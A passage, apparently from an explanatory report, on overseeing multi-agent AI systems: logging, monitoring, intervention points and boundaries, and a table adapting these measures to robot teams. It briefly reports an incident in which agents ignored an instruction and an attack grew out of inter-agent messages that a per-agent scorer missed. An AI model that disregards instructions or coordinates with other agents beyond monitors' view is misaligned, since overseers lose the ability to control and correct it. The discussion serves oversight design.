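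He proposes "coordination transparency", which consists of logs of the agents' interactions, live monitoring of how they coordinate, points where someone or something can intervene, and limits on what they may do. The July incident supports his diagnosis, because OpenAI's automated scorer judged each agent on its own task, but the attack grew out of messages between agents.

*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) argues that average acceptance rates for agents' change requests hide differences between repositories, the shared code stores where agents work. Anyone judging or overseeing the agents should therefore consider the repository too. The paper cites a collection of 930,292 such requests in 116,211 repositories. But the differences between repositories were no more important where several agents worked, so the paper isn't evidence that interaction between agents caused them.

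Bohr's argument gives good reason to doubt that a person can understand the group by reading individual outputs. It is less convincing as a case against people having authority over the group, because his own proposal needs somebody to choose the boundaries and decide when to intervene. A person can refuse 1,000 agents access to a bank account, for example, without being able to follow what they are all doing. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that a person can set the goal, approve a plan, confirm a transaction, intervene during the work, inspect the result or investigate an incident.

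In PyBot, the server could refuse administrator access without anyone following the agents' conversation. People can make such decisions before the work starts, and a large number of messages doesn't make them harder. It is still disputed whether people can choose good boundaries for coordination they can't predict. Agents can ignore an instruction, as OpenAI's did, and even a boundary they can't cross protects only what its author thought to include.

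People may also decide that the drawbacks of full oversight outweigh its benefits. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that full oversight can undermine the main reason for using agents, which is that they work on their own. Some decisions may still need a person, so this is an argument for choosing those decisions carefully.

### Which measures carry over to robots?

Much of the evidence for these arrangements comes from software, and Reid and colleagues explicitly limit their framework to language-model agents. The same ideas can apply to robots, but most of them need changes:

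| Arrangement | What changes with robots |
|---|---|
| Approving members | A robot may need approval again after a lesson, even though the machine is the same |
| Capping team size | Price and floor space already limit numbers, but many robots can still share one faulty policy |
| Identities and logs | A serial number identifies the arm, so the log must also record the current policy and who or what taught it |
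| Expiring permissions | The robot must put down its load before its permission to move runs out |
| Stopping the team | Each robot needs a safe way to stop, which for a drone means landing |
| AI monitoring | The monitor has to interpret camera images and forces as well as messages |

Logs and named overseers are the easiest arrangements to apply to machine-formed teams. A screen beside the cobot showing "new task since yesterday: scraping, taught by Ana" could have warned Ben before he reached in. Approving roles is also practical, and the ready-made tactics in the OFFSET exercise already restricted what each group of robots would do.

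Robots are easier to oversee than software agents in one way, because runtime monitors can limit their speed, force and position without interpreting their messages. But limits on each robot may not prevent a danger that the team creates. If two robots carry a sheet of glass and only one stops, the glass may break even though both stayed within their limits. The stop has to reach both at the same moment, and engineers have to decide beforehand whether the robots should freeze with the glass in the air or lower it together.
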